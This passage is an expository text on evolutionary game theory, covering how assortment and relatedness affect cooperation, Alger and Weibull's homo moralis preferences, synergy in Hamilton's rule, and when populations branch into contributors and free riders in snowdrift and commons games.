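For the snowdrift game, Iyer and Killingback used B = 5z − z² and C = 4.8x − 1.6x². The singular strategy is 0.25 under random mixing, 0.75 at r = 0.2 and 1 at r = 0.6. In the commons game, with B = x + 2x² − 0.0834x³ and C = z², the singular strategy falls from 2.0 to 0.72 as r rises from 0 to 0.3. The simulated populations gathered at the singular strategy only when r was above 0.2 in the snowdrift game and above 0.3 in the commons game. At lower values, they split into two groups.

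Another snowdrift game, with B = 3z − 0.2z² and C = 4x − 1.5x², has a repeller. Every simulation started at an investment of 0.3. Under random mixing the repeller is higher, at 0.45, so investment collapsed. By the formula, the repeller falls below 0.3 when r exceeds about 0.12, and Iyer and Killingback report a switch to full investment at r = 0.13.

This agreement shows that the predictions hold despite chance effects and a finite population, but it is not evidence that real populations behave this way, because the program paired individuals by the same constant r that the theory assumes.

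### Homo moralis

In all these models individuals inherit an amount. People might instead inherit or learn preferences, and choose amounts that satisfy them. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull worked out which preferences evolution would then favour. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found that a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality is evolutionarily stable. An individual with these preferences, when choosing x against a partner who chooses y, maximises

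u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The first term is the individual's actual payoff. The second is what the individual would earn if the partner acted the same way, weighted by κ, the degree of morality. Setting κ = 0 gives the selfish *homo oeconomicus* of economics textbooks, while κ = 1 gives what Alger and Weibull call *homo kantiensis*, who always does what would be best if everyone did it. The stable degree of morality is κ = r.

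In the donation game with B = 2x − x² and C = x², a person's best investment does not depend on the partner's. A person with κ = 1/4 therefore maximises (2x − x²)/4 − x² by investing 0.2, the same amount that evolves at r = 1/4 if individuals inherit amounts directly. The match is general because the slope of u in x at y = x is π₁ + κπ₂, which is the selection gradient with κ in place of r. In the snowdrift game, two people with κ = 1/4 will likewise invest 0.75 each, if each expects the other to.

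Setting κ = r also shows why the preference is stable. The formula for u becomes rπ(x, x) + (1 − r)π(x, y), Grafen's payoff to a rare mutant that plays x where everyone else plays y. Residents who maximise u already play the strategy that would earn a rare mutant the most, so a mutant can at best match their payoff by playing the same strategy. If residents' preferences lead them to a different strategy, some alternative would earn a rare mutant more, and a type that always plays it can invade.

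The working-paper version of *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) contains the proof and its assumptions. Individuals in a large population are matched in pairs to play a symmetric game, and the degree of assortment is exogenous. They can have almost any preferences that a continuous function can represent. Preferences determine what people do, but only payoffs determine which preferences spread. Individuals know how common each preference type is and how likely they are to meet it, but they don't know their partner's type. Given those odds, each makes the best choice according to their own preferences.

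The stability part of the result requires that individuals with κ = r have a single best reply to the strategies they would settle on. The instability part requires a wide enough range of possible mutants, including, for every strategy, a type that always plays it. It also applies only to residents whose preferences lead them to one particular strategy.

Under these conditions, selfishness is unstable at any positive r if it leads people to choose differently than they would with a degree of morality κ = r. It survives where payoffs do not depend on what others do, since morality then makes no difference to the choice. Alger and Weibull also infer that the same person should show a higher degree of morality in a family, where assortment is high, than in a large anonymous market. Researchers can test this by estimating people's preferences.

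Selection in a single game can determine how much individuals invest, but not why. Alger and Weibull acknowledge that no type is stable against a mutant that behaves identically, since both earn the same. In the donation game at r = 1/4, a type that always invests 0.2 does as well as *homo moralis*. So does an altruist who maximises π(x, y) + απ(y, x) with a weight of α = 1/4 on the partner's payoff. But the *homo moralis* formula works in every game the theorem covers, whereas altruism with weight r amounts to the added-payoff method and fails in games such as the one in which partners gain by matching left or right.

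A higher degree of morality does not always make someone a better partner either. Alger and Weibull give an example they credit to the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two people who both play A earn 0.5 each, and two who both play B earn nothing. If one plays A and the other B, the A-player earns 2 and the B-player 1. In a country where everyone plays A, a selfish visitor plays B, because 1 is better than 0.5, and the local partner earns 2. An altruist also plays B. A *homo kantiensis* plays A 60 per cent of the time, because that would be best if both partners followed the same rule. The local partner then earns only 1.1 on average.

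Alger and Weibull's theorem covers populations with one established type, and they list stable differences in preferences as an open question. This is a gap in a theory of human motives, since people differ in how much they cooperate. The theorem's restriction to isolated pairs has proved less serious. In *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2019) studied small groups connected by limited migration, again with private preferences. They found a similar mixture of self-interest and Kantian concern, but at the level of fitness. Fitness can differ from material payoff because a neighbour who receives help may use it to compete with the helper's offspring.

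The most consequential assumption is that preferences are private. If people can tell how moral a partner is, they can adjust to it, and the effect depends on the game. In the snowdrift game with benefits that level off, one person's extra work makes the other's less valuable, so someone who recognises that their partner is a hard worker has reason to slack. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. Actions are strategic complements if one person's extra effort makes the other's more worthwhile. In *A generalization of Hamilton's rules*, Alger and Weibull found that when behaviour rules evolve, rather than actions, social dilemmas with strategic substitutes produce less cooperation than Hamilton's rule predicts, and those with complements produce more. Actions in the donation game are neither, because one person's investment does not change the value of the other's.

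In *Evolution of Semi-Kantian Preferences in Two-Player Assortative Interactions*, Alger and Lehmann (2023) compared the cases directly by letting κ evolve in small steps. With private preferences, κ generally evolves to equal the relatedness of the partners, so gradual evolution reaches the stable value. If partners can observe each other's preferences but not adapt their own, κ evolves to a value that depends on the game and on how the population lives and reproduces. If they can also adapt their preferences to their partner's type, several outcomes are stable. In one of them, individuals are fully Kantian towards their own type and treat everyone else as they would if relatedness were zero.

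## How does synergy change the condition for cooperation?

Hamilton's rule treats the benefit of help as fixed, whether or not the recipient also helps. But two hunters may catch prey that neither could catch alone, while a second caller who reports the same fire achieves nothing. Synergy is the part of the payoff that arises only when both partners cooperate. It is positive for the hunters and negative for the callers.

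The biologist David Queller worked synergy into Hamilton's rule in *Kinship, reciprocity and synergism in the evolution of social behaviour* (1985). Start from the donation game, in which a cooperator pays c to give its partner b, and add an amount d to both payoffs when both partners cooperate. Two cooperators then earn b − c + d each, and the other payoffs stay the same. If a fraction p of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are

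cooperator: (b + d)[r + (1 − r)p] − c

defector: b(1 − r)p

and cooperators do better if

rb − c + d[r + (1 − r)p] > 0.

The new term is d multiplied by the probability that a cooperator meets another cooperator. Queller called such probabilities coefficients of synergism, by analogy with the coefficient of relatedness. This probability grows as cooperation spreads, so p no longer cancels out, and the condition for cooperation depends on how common cooperation already is.

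When cooperators are very rare, p is close to zero and they spread if r > c/(b + d). When nearly everyone cooperates, p is close to 1 and they keep defectors out if r > (c − d)/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the thresholds are:

| Synergy d | Rare cooperators invade if | Established cooperators hold if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | r > 1/3 | r > 1/3 |
| 1 | r > 1/4 | r > 0 |
| −1 | r > 1/2 | r > 2/3 |

With d = 1, cooperation is easier to maintain than to start. At r = 0.2, cooperators die out if they make up less than a quarter of the population and take over if they make up more. At r = 0.1, the threshold is two thirds.

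With d = −1, cooperators do best relative to defectors when they are rare, because few of their encounters are with each other. If r lies between 1/2 and 2/3, they can invade but not take over. At r = 0.6 they settle at half the population. A cooperator there meets another cooperator 80 per cent of the time and earns 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6. A defector meets a cooperator 20 per cent of the time and earns 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

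Any symmetric game with two strategies fits this scheme. In the hawk-dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, if playing dove counts as cooperation, then b = 3, c = −1 and d = −2. The cost is negative because backing down from a hawk is better than fighting it. At r = 1/4 the formula gives an equilibrium of five sixths doves, as Grafen's method did. When one pure strategy invades another, the error in the added-payoff method is r times d.

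### Shovelling and rowing

Iyer and Killingback worked out how much assortment leads to full cooperation in two other games. In the two-strategy snowdrift game, a snowdrift blocks two people's way home. Getting home is worth 1 to each, and clearing the road costs ρ, which is less than 1. If both shovel, they split the cost. Under random mixing, some people shovel and others don't, because a person does better by shovelling if the other won't.

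In the sculling game, two people row one boat. If both row, each gains 2, and if only one does, each gains 1/2. Rowing reduces the rower's payoff by ρ, which here lies between 1/2 and 3/2. A player therefore does better by rowing if the partner rows and by idling if the partner idles, so under random mixing either everyone ends up rowing or everyone ends up idling, depending on the share of rowers at the start.

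The table shows both games in Queller's terms, next to the donation game with a benefit of 1. The last two columns give the degree of assortment above which cooperation takes over from any starting frequency.

| Game | c | b | d | Threshold | At ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | ρ | 1 | 0 | r > ρ | 0.8 |
| Snowdrift | ρ − 1 | 1 | ρ/2 − 1 | r > ρ/2 | 0.4 |
| Sculling | ρ − 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | r > 2ρ/3 − 1/3 | 0.2 |

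Below the threshold, assortment still helps cooperation, but its effect depends on the game. In the snowdrift game with ρ = 0.8, a third of the population shovels under random mixing and 58 per cent does at r = 0.2. In the sculling game, either everyone rows or no one does at a stable end point. Assortment lowers the share of rowers needed at the start for rowing to spread, from 30 per cent under random mixing to 17 per cent at r = 0.1.

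The initial share of rowers matters more when rowing takes more effort. At ρ = 1.2, rowing can spread from a few rowers among idlers only if r is above 0.47, but if half the population already rows, an r of 0.2 is enough.

### When cooperation is a matter of degree

Now let each individual invest an amount between 0 and 1, with synergy proportional to the product of the two investments:

π(x, y) = by − cx + dxy.

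The same formula gives the average payoff when x and y are probabilities of cooperating. Under assortment, a mutant that invests y among residents that invest x has invasion fitness

(y − x)[rb − c + (1 + r)dx] + rd(y − x)².

The squared term comes from encounters between two mutants, whose extra investments combine. If the mutation is small, this term is negligible (0.0001 × rd for a mutation of 0.01). The remaining expression in brackets is the selection gradient, so synergy between the mutants' extra investments does not affect the direction of selection.

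Synergy with the residents' existing investment remains in the condition. The bracket equals r(b + dx) − (c − dx), which is Hamilton's rule at the margin, and d disappears from it only when residents invest nothing.

Whether cooperation can start therefore depends on the size of the mutation. Take b = 3, c = 1, d = 1 and r = 0.3, in a population that invests nothing. A mutant that invests 0.1 does worse than the residents by 0.007, but one that invests 1 does better by 0.2. Any mutant that invests more than 1/3 can invade. With the same b, c and d, evolution in small steps cannot start unless r exceeds 1/3, although full cooperators can invade once r exceeds 1/4.

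When synergy is negative, the advantage shifts to small investments. With d = −1 and r = 0.4, a mutant that invests 0.1 gains 0.016, while one that cooperates fully loses 0.2. Through small mutations, the population evolves to an investment of (3r − 1)/(1 + r), which is 0.14 at r = 0.4 and 0.5 at r = 0.6. At r = 0.6, individuals who all invest 0.5 each earn 0.75, compared with an average of 0.6 in an even mixture of full cooperators and defectors.

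At r = 0.6, the squared term for a mutant among these residents is −0.6(y − 0.5)², so mutants that invest more or less than the residents cannot invade. In this game, the sign of d determines whether a singular strategy is an ESS.

### Groups of three or more

With two players, cooperation always becomes more advantageous as it spreads if d is positive, and less advantageous if d is negative. In *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping*, Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2014) argue that this is too simple for groups, because d combines two different effects.

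Synergies of kind arise when help is worth more, or less, to those who also help. Lions that hunt together share the kill among the hunters, so the synergy is positive. Sterile worker ants help a queen who is not herself a worker, so the synergy is negative. Synergies of scale arise when several helpers achieve more or less than the sum of what each would achieve alone. Yeast cells that make the sugar-digesting enzyme invertase face diminishing returns, since each extra unit of glucose adds less to growth.

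A common model of scale lets n cooperators in a group produce a total benefit of

b(1 + δ + δ² + … + δⁿ⁻¹),

which all members share equally, whether or not they contributed. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) uses this formula, as does *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026). If δ is greater than 1, each further cooperator adds more than the last. If δ is less than 1, each adds less, which Hauert and colleagues, writing in 2006, called discounting.

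Peña and colleagues' method shows how relatedness affects cooperation in such groups. It assumes that each player cooperates with probability z, which evolves in small steps. When a player in a group of m switches from defecting to cooperating while k of the others cooperate, the switch changes both the player's own payoff and the total payoff of the others. The method multiplies the change in the others' payoff by κ, a measure of relatedness that allows for competition between neighbours, and adds the change in the player's own payoff. It then averages this sum over k, weighting each value by how likely the player is to meet that many cooperators. If the average is positive, z rises.

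In the model of scale, the average works out as

(b/m)[1 + κ(m − 1)](1 − z + δz)ᵐ⁻¹ − c.

For example, let m = 3, b = 2 and c = 1. When nobody cooperates, z is zero and the synergy parameter δ has no effect, so cooperation starts only if κ exceeds 1/4. This is the group version of the result for pairs with small mutations. Once cooperation has started, the outcome also depends on δ. With δ = 0.5 and κ = 1/2, players end up cooperating 27 per cent of the time. With δ = 1.5, cooperation that has started rises to full cooperation, and even at κ = 0.1 it survives if players already cooperate more than 24 per cent of the time.

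Cooperation is harder to start in larger groups because each contributor gets back a smaller share of what it adds. With ten players instead of three, cooperation starts only if κ exceeds 0.44. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* reports that the thresholds for cooperation also grow with group size in well-mixed populations, with or without synergy.

These examples have synergies of scale but not of kind, since everyone shares the benefit. Peña and colleagues call this whole-group helping, and distinguish it from help that reaches only other helpers or only non-helpers. The gut bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium* is an example of help that reaches only non-helpers. Some cells burst and release virulence factors, causing inflammation that removes competitors and benefits the cells that did not burst. The inflammation also seems to rise more than proportionally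 with the amount released, so the synergy is negative in kind and positive in scale.

As a toy version, suppose that three cells share a site. A cell that bursts loses 1, and if exactly two burst, the third gains 10. The combined gain from bursting is then −1 if neither of the others bursts, −1 + 10κ if one does, and −11 if both do, because the cell also gives up the 10 it would have received. Averaged over these cases, with z now the probability of bursting, it is

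−1 + 20κz − (10 + 20κ)z².

When cells are unrelated (κ = 0), this is always negative and bursting disappears. At κ = 1/2, it is positive when z is between 0.14 and 0.36. A population that starts below 0.14 evolves to no bursting, and one that starts above 0.14 settles at 0.36.

Peña and colleagues call this bistable coexistence. It cannot happen in a two-player game, because the average gain is linear in z and so crosses zero at most once. Relatedness has an abrupt effect here. When κ is below about 0.43, no level of bursting can persist. Just above that value, a population that already bursts often enough settles at a level of around 0.23.

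### Does Hamilton's rule always hold?

In the two-strategy game with synergy, comparing 3r with 1 gives the wrong answer. Biologists disagree about whether this means Hamilton's rule fails. In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson claimed in *Nature* that the rule "almost never holds", and more than a hundred biologists defended it. In *Hamilton's rule and its discontents*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes a special version of the rule that needs restrictive assumptions from a general one that doesn't.

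In the special version, b and c are fixed effects of an act, and synergy breaks it. Queller set out a very general version in *A general model for kin selection* (1992), and others have since built on it. It redefines b and c as statistical quantities. Score cooperators 1 and defectors 0, as before, and find the values of b and c that make

constant − c × (own score) + b × (partner's score)

fit everybody's fitness as closely as possible, by least squares. Substituting this into Price's equation gives rb − c times the variance of the scores, as in the donation game. The fit may be poor, but that doesn't matter. Least squares guarantees that whatever the formula misses is uncorrelated with an individual's own score, so it contributes nothing to the change in p.

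In the game with b = 3, c = 1 and d = 1, the fitted benefit is 3 plus s and the fitted cost is 1 minus s, where

s = [r + (1 − r)p]/(1 + r).

At r = 0.2 the fitted values are:

| Share of cooperators | Fitted b | Fitted c | r × fitted b | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.23 | 0.77 | 0.65 | falls |
| 0.25 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | balances |
| 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | rises |

The rule gets the direction right every time, but b and c are different in every row, although the game is the same throughout.

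Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, which defends inclusive fitness against a proposed replacement, see no difficulty in this. They show that when payoffs have only weak effects on fitness, cooperation is the more common strategy in the long run if

r(b + d/2) > c − d/2,

apart from terms for competition between neighbours. Half the synergy goes to the actor's account and half to the recipient's. These are the fitted values for a population in which half the individuals cooperate.

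Critics object that the regression version explains nothing. In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, Allen (2025) argues, as he, Nowak and two others did in 2017, that the method cannot predict the change in a trait's frequency because it requires that change as an input. The table supports this. A biologist who measured b and c when a tenth of the population cooperated, and assumed they were constant, would conclude that cooperation always declines at r = 0.2. In fact, it spreads once more than a quarter of the population cooperates.

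The economist Matthijs van Veelen shows in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* that the rule can fail when costs and benefits are defined by what would happen if a cooperator stopped cooperating. Suppose that r = 0.2 in the same game and a fifth of the population cooperates. A cooperator then meets another 36 per cent of the time. By stopping, it would save 1 and lose 0.36 of synergy on average, so its cost of cooperating is 0.64. Its partner would lose 3.36 on average. Since 0.2 × 3.36 is 0.67, the rule predicts that cooperation will spread. But cooperators earn 0.44 and defectors 0.48, so cooperation declines. The calculation counts the synergy between two cooperators twice, once for each of them.

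Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, proposes to keep the regression but to choose the formula that suits the case. If fitness depends on whether both partners cooperate, the formula should include a term for that. The rule then becomes

r₀₁b₀₁ + r₁₁b₁₁ > c,

where r₀₁ is ordinary relatedness, b₀₁ the ordinary benefit, b₁₁ the synergy, and r₁₁ = r + (1 − r)p. This is Queller's condition of 1985. The payoffs b₀₁, b₁₁ and c stay constant as p changes, and only r₁₁ moves. More complicated interactions need more terms, and if b₁₁ is zero the rule reduces to Hamilton's.

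Van Veelen defends this choice by considering a formula that drops the partner too and fits fitness to an individual's own score alone. The resulting rule is that cooperation spreads if cooperators have more offspring than defectors. This rule is always right and as general as the regression version of Hamilton's rule, but nobody uses it to explain altruism because it leaves out the reason altruists do well. Van Veelen concludes that always being right does not make Hamilton's rule the best description, and that leaving out synergy omits a cause in the same way.

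Leaving a squared term out of a regression can produce a false linear effect. Van Veelen simulated a trait with no social effects, generating offspring for 27,500 parents whose expected number of offspring was 1 + p², where p was the parent's own trait value. A straight-line fit gave a linear effect of 0.98, although the true linear effect was zero. With a squared term added, the fit gave 0.04 for the linear effect and 0.94 for the squared effect, whose true value was 1.

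If this is right, many field studies were designed to answer the wrong question. Van Veelen counts 12 studies that set out to test Hamilton's rule using regression estimates of costs and benefits. The rule holds by construction when costs and benefits are estimated this way, so these studies could not have refuted it. Biologists can instead test how fitness depends on the behaviour of both partners, and hence which version of the rule applies.

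The referees of van Veelen's paper disagreed in the reports that *eLife* published. One rejected its premise, arguing that Hamilton's rule is already exact and extra terms cannot improve it. Another replied, in effect, that the paper had never denied this, and after revision endorsed van Veelen's answer to the objection. The second referee had also noted that supporters of the regression version, such as Andy Gardner, Stuart West and Geoff Wild in 2011, do not see themselves as doing statistical inference. On this view, b and c describe a population at one moment, which is a problem only if someone calls them causes or uses them to predict.

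The remaining referee welcomed a possible reconciliation but doubted that field biologists could estimate the extra terms, since they can rarely estimate even b, c and r. Van Veelen's version better describes a change that has already been observed, but Allen, who is sympathetic, concedes that it does not predict the outcome of selection either.

The case for the extra term is strongest where individuals either cooperate fully or not at all. The term matters less when investment evolves in small steps, because the marginal benefit and cost follow directly from the game and need no fitting. In the game with d = 1, if everyone invests 0.1, the marginal benefit to the partner is 3.1 and the marginal cost to the investor is 0.9, whatever the value of r.

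## Does assortment stop a population from splitting into contributors and free riders?

Hamilton's rule at the margin predicts how much a population will come to invest, but not whether everyone will go on investing the same amount. Under random mixing, some snowdrift and commons populations evolve to an intermediate level and then split into a group that invests or consumes heavily and a group that does so very little. In Iyer and Killingback's simulations, these splits disappeared once r was high enough. They conjecture that assortment inhibits evolutionary branching in general, but in some other games a population splits only because of assortment.

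### What a split requires

A population at a singular strategy x\* stays uniform if every nearby mutant does worse there than the residents. Since the selection gradient is zero at x\*, the outcome depends on how payoffs curve. When a mutant meets a resident, only the mutant's investment differs from x\*, and its payoff curves at the rate π₁₁. When it meets its own type, both investments differ, and the rate is π₁₁ + 2π₁₂ + π₂₂. Weighting these rates by 1 − r and r shows that x\* is an ESS against nearby mutants if

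π₁₁ + 2rπ₁₂ + rπ₂₂ < 0.

By the condition for convergence stability, the population evolves towards x\* if

π₁₁ + (1 + r)π₁₂ + rπ₂₂ < 0.

The left-hand sides of the two conditions differ by (1 − r)π₁₂. Branching occurs where the population evolves towards x\* but x\* is not an ESS, which means that

0 < π₁₁ + 2rπ₁₂ + rπ₂₂ < −(1 − r)π₁₂.

A population can split into contributors and free riders only if π₁₂ is negative, so that one partner's investment lowers the return on the other's, as in a snowdrift game with benefits that level off. In the donation game π₁₂ is zero, so the population never branches, whatever the value of r. It also does not branch if synergy is positive, or in any game if r = 1.

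The reason becomes clearer from a comparison of two strategies, x and y. Each can persist alongside the other if each has positive invasion fitness when rare. The sum of the two invasion fitnesses is

(1 − r)[π(x, y) + π(y, x) − π(x, x) − π(y, y)].

If both are positive, the bracket is also positive, so mixed pairs earn more on average than matched pairs. The sum shrinks with 1 − r because assortment makes mixed pairs rarer.

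### The snowdrift game

One of Iyer and Killingback's snowdrift games has B(z) = 5z − z² and C(x) = 4.8x − 1.6x², with investments between 0 and 1. Its singular strategy is

x\* = (0.2 + 5r)/(0.8 + 4r),

and the population evolves towards it at every r. Now consider a mutant that invests x\* + h. Its costs level off, which gives it an advantage of 1.6h². When it meets a resident, the total investment changes by h, and diminishing returns cost it h². When it meets its own type, the total changes by 2h, and they cost it 4h². The remaining effects cancel at x\*, so the mutant's invasion fitness is

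1.6h² − (1 − r)h² − 4rh² = (0.6 − 3r)h².

This is positive when r is below 0.2, so mutants on both sides of x\* can invade, and negative when r is above 0.2, so no mutants can.

Because the payoffs are quadratic, a mutant's fitness in a population with two strategies is a parabola in its investment. Below r = 0.2 the parabola opens upwards. The two established strategies can both persist only if they have equal fitness, so they lie on opposite sides of the parabola's lowest point. Selection then pushes them apart until one invests nothing and the other invests the maximum. The table compares the payoff at the singular strategy with the payoff after a split.

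| r | Singular strategy | Payoff if all use it | Outcome | Payoff after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.15 | splits | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 2.22 | splits | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 2.69 | stays uniform | – |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.80 | stays uniform | – |

Under random mixing, the split raises the average payoff from 1.15 to 1.6, with two fifths of the population investing fully. But when a full investor meets a non-investor, the investor earns only 0.8 while the non-investor earns 4. Once assortment (r) exceeds about 0.04, the split lowers the average payoff. Just below r = 0.2, a split population averages 2.4, while just above it, a uniform population investing about 0.75 averages 2.55.

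The parabola opens downwards above r = 0.2, so a population that has already split does not stay split. At r = 0.25 the two groups can still coexist at first, but selection moves them towards each other. Sasaki and Okada found the same merging under random mixing in games where the singular strategy is an ESS.

### The commons game

Iyer and Killingback's commons game has B(x) = x + 2x² − 0.0834x³ and C(z) = z², and consumption can be anything from 0 to 3. Under random mixing, consumption evolves to 2, where everyone earns −6.67, and the population then splits. If the branches evolve to 0 and 3, 54 per cent of the population consume 3 and everyone averages −4.87. This is better than before the split, but far worse than the zero everyone would earn by consuming nothing.

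In the commons game π₁₂ and π₂₂ both equal −C″(2x), and the ESS condition becomes

B″(x\*) − (1 + 3r)C″(2x\*) < 0.

For this game the condition holds when r is above 0.27, the point at which consumption has fallen to about 0.79. Iyer and Killingback's figure shows the switch at 0.3, probably because of rounding.

Assortment therefore has two benefits in these games, as Iyer and Killingback emphasise. It raises cooperation, and it makes very unequal outcomes less likely.

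### Larger groups and uncertain relatedness

The result for the snowdrift game was not new. In *Effects of Relatedness on the Evolution of Cooperation in Nonlinear Public Goods Games*, Coder Gylling and Brännström (2018) had already found that relatedness reduces the scope for branching in groups of any size. The two-player snowdrift game is a special case of theirs, as a referee pointed out and Iyer and Killingback acknowledged in the published version. Coder Gylling and Brännström built on work by Daniel Cornforth and colleagues, who in 2012 introduced relatedness into continuous public goods games and derived the stability conditions. The 2012 study covered three benefit functions with costs proportional to investment, which rules out branching because a mutant can gain only if the cost curve bends.

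In Coder Gylling and Brännström's game, N individuals invest, share the benefit of their total investment equally, and each pay for their own investment. Let K be the number of group members that share an individual's strategy by descent, including the individual itself. The average of K/N is μ, and its variance is σ². A singular strategy is convergence stable if

NμB″ − C″ < 0,

and it is an ESS if

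N(μ² + σ²)B″ − C″ < 0,

where B″ is the curvature of the benefit at the group's total investment. Since K/N is never more than 1, its average square, μ² + σ², is never more than μ. That gap leaves room for branching.

The possible outcomes depend on whether costs and benefits accelerate, so that each further unit adds more than the last, or level off.

| Benefits | Costs | Where small mutations lead | Can the population branch? |
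|---|---|---|---|
| level off | accelerate | to one level, which rises with relatedness | no |
| accelerate | level off | to zero or to the maximum, sometimes depending on the start | no |
| accelerate | accelerate | to an intermediate level, or to an extreme | no |
| level off | level off | to an intermediate level, or to an extreme | yes |

When benefits level off and costs accelerate, Coder Gylling and Brännström prove that no mutation, large or small, can invade the final level of investment. When benefits accelerate, two strategies can never both invade each other, because mixed groups produce less on average than groups in which everyone invests the same amount. Coder Gylling and Brännström mistakenly claim that if benefits accelerate and costs level off, full cooperators and defectors can coexist whenever there is an interior singular strategy and a large mutation brings them together.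 The mistake comes from a term with the wrong sign in their proof.

In one example where benefits and costs both level off, groups have ten members, B(z) = 20z − z² and C(x) = 6x − 2.75x². Investment rises above zero if μ exceeds 0.3. If every individual has the same number of relatives in its group (σ² = 0), the population branches when μ is between 0.3 and about 0.52. Simulated populations split at μ = 0.4 and stayed uniform at μ = 0.8. These values of μ look high partly because each individual counts as its own relative. In a group of ten, μ = 0.4 means that each other member has a one-third chance of being a relative.

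Variance in relatedness also affects whether a population splits. Suppose that every individual always has exactly three relatives among its nine companions. Then μ = 0.4 and μ² + σ² = 0.16. If instead all nine companions are relatives with probability one third, and otherwise none are, μ is still 0.4 but μ² + σ² is 0.34. Both populations evolve to an investment of 0.8, because the selection gradient depends only on μ. Only the first population then splits, because splitting here requires μ² + σ² to be below 0.275.

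Diminishing returns explain the difference. If K members of a group all invest slightly more than the residents, the loss from diminishing returns grows with the square of K, so the loss is larger when ten mutants share one group than when they are spread across several. In pairs, r determines both the average and the variance of K, so their effects can be separated only in groups of three or more.

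### Games in which assortment causes a split

Iyer and Killingback expect their conjecture to hold for evolutionary systems beyond the games they studied, including populations on networks. In their simulations of the snowdrift and commons games on networks, branching was less likely when individuals had few neighbours, as they had predicted.

The ESS condition shows when the conjecture can fail. At a fixed level of investment, raising r changes the left-hand side at the rate 2π₁₂ + π₂₂. In the snowdrift and commons games, π₂₂ equals π₁₂, which must be negative for branching to occur, so assortment's direct effect is stabilising. But if π₂₂ is positive and more than twice the size of π₁₂, assortment makes it easier for mutants to invade. This happens when the benefit of help accelerates so strongly that doubling the partner's investment much more than doubles its value.

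The following game has this property, for investments between 0 and 1:

π(x, y) = −0.2x + y − x²/2 − xy + 2.5y².

Investing always lowers an individual's own payoff and raises its partner's, as in the donation game. But the more an individual invests, the less it gains from its partner's help. A non-investor gains 1.1 from a partner that invests 0.5, and 3.5 from one that invests 1. The singular strategy is (r − 0.2)/(2 − 4r), and the population evolves towards it if r is below 0.5. The left-hand side of the ESS condition is 3r − 1, so the outcome changes as r rises:

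| r | Outcome under small mutations |
|---|---|
| below 0.2 | nobody invests |
| 0.2 to 1/3 | everyone invests the same amount, up to 0.2 |
| 1/3 to 0.44 | the population reaches an intermediate level and splits |
| above 0.44 | everyone invests fully |

At r = 0.4 the population converges on an investment of 0.5, where a mutant that invests y has invasion fitness 0.1(y − 0.5)². If the mutant's investment differs from 0.5 by h, then, leaving out the effects that cancel, it loses 0.5h² when it meets a resident and gains h² when it meets its own type. At r = 0.4 the average is 0.1h², and under random mixing it would be −0.5h². Mutants that invest more than the residents give each other help that accelerates with investment. Mutants that invest less save on their own costs, which also accelerate, and lose relatively little help from each other.

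The two branches evolve until half the population invests 0 and the other half invests 1. Both groups then have an average payoff of 1.05, compared with 0.65 when everyone invested 0.5. Above r = 0.44, selection on small mutations favours full investment, but a mutant that invests nothing can still invade a population of full investors until r reaches about 0.49.

The conjecture can also fail in the commons game itself. Iyer and Killingback simplified their analysis by fixing the ratios between some of the coefficients, and their conclusion depends on that choice. Keep C(z) = z² but let

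B(x) = x/4 + 3x² − x³/3,

which also accelerates at first and then begins to level off. Under random mixing, consumption settles at 2.12 and the population stays uniform. If r is between 1/6 and 1/2 the population branches, and above 1/2 it is uniform again.

Assortment has two opposing effects in this example. It makes mutants bear more of the cost of their own overconsumption, which tends to keep the population uniform. But it also lowers consumption to a level where benefits accelerate strongly, which favours a split. As r rises from 0 to 1/3, (1 + 3r)C″ rises from 2 to 4. Meanwhile, consumption falls from 2.12 to 0.93, and B″ rises from 1.76 to 4.13, slightly above (1 + 3r)C″, so the population splits.

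The example with accelerating help lacks this second effect because its curvatures are the same at every level of investment. A general result on branching would therefore have to restrict both how payoffs curve and how that curvature changes as cooperation rises. Complete assortment prevents branching in every game, but moderate assortment may not.

### When relatives also compete

Grafen's rule does not account for who competes with whom. In nature, individuals often meet relatives because offspring stay close to their parents. Neighbours then compete as well as interact, so a result for constant r may not carry over.

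It does carry over in a model of competition for food. *Population structure inhibits evolutionary diversification under competition for resources* (Day 2001) considers a population of many small patches, in which a fraction d of offspring leave for a random patch each generation. Individuals specialise on a type of resource, such as seeds of a certain size, and compete most strongly with others that have similar specialities. In a large, well-mixed population, selection favours diversification if the variance of the resource distribution exceeds the variance that describes how competition declines as specialities differ more.

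Small patches and limited dispersal make diversification harder. With two individuals per patch, no adult survival and no cost of dispersal, Day finds that diversification requires the ratio of the variances to exceed 2/[d(2 − d)], where d is the fraction of offspring that disperse. This threshold is 2 if all offspring disperse, 2.7 if half do and 10.5 if a tenth do. For any resource distribution, a low enough dispersal rate prevents diversification. Day argues that a mutant gains by being different from its competitors, but if few offspring leave, its competitors are usually mutants too.

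Wakano and Lehmann (2014), in *Evolutionary branching in deme-structured populations*, studied the snowdrift game with B(z) = 6z − 1.4z² and C(x) = 4.56x − 1.6x². Under random mixing, contributions evolve to 0.6 and the population then splits. They divided the population into groups of fixed size, called demes, and let a fraction m of offspring migrate. Generations did not overlap. In simulations with 1,000 demes of eight individuals, the population split at m = 0.6 and m = 0.4 but not at m = 0.2. Their formula gives a threshold of m = 0.368. Further simulations agreed closely, with the population splitting at 0.38, staying uniform at 0.34 and behaving erratically at 0.36.

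The threshold is 0.504 for demes of four and 0.210 for demes of twenty, and both correspond to a relatedness within demes of about 0.076. Under Grafen's rule, r = 0.048 would be enough to stop branching in the same game. Local competition therefore raises the relatedness needed, but the required level is still lower than that between cousins.

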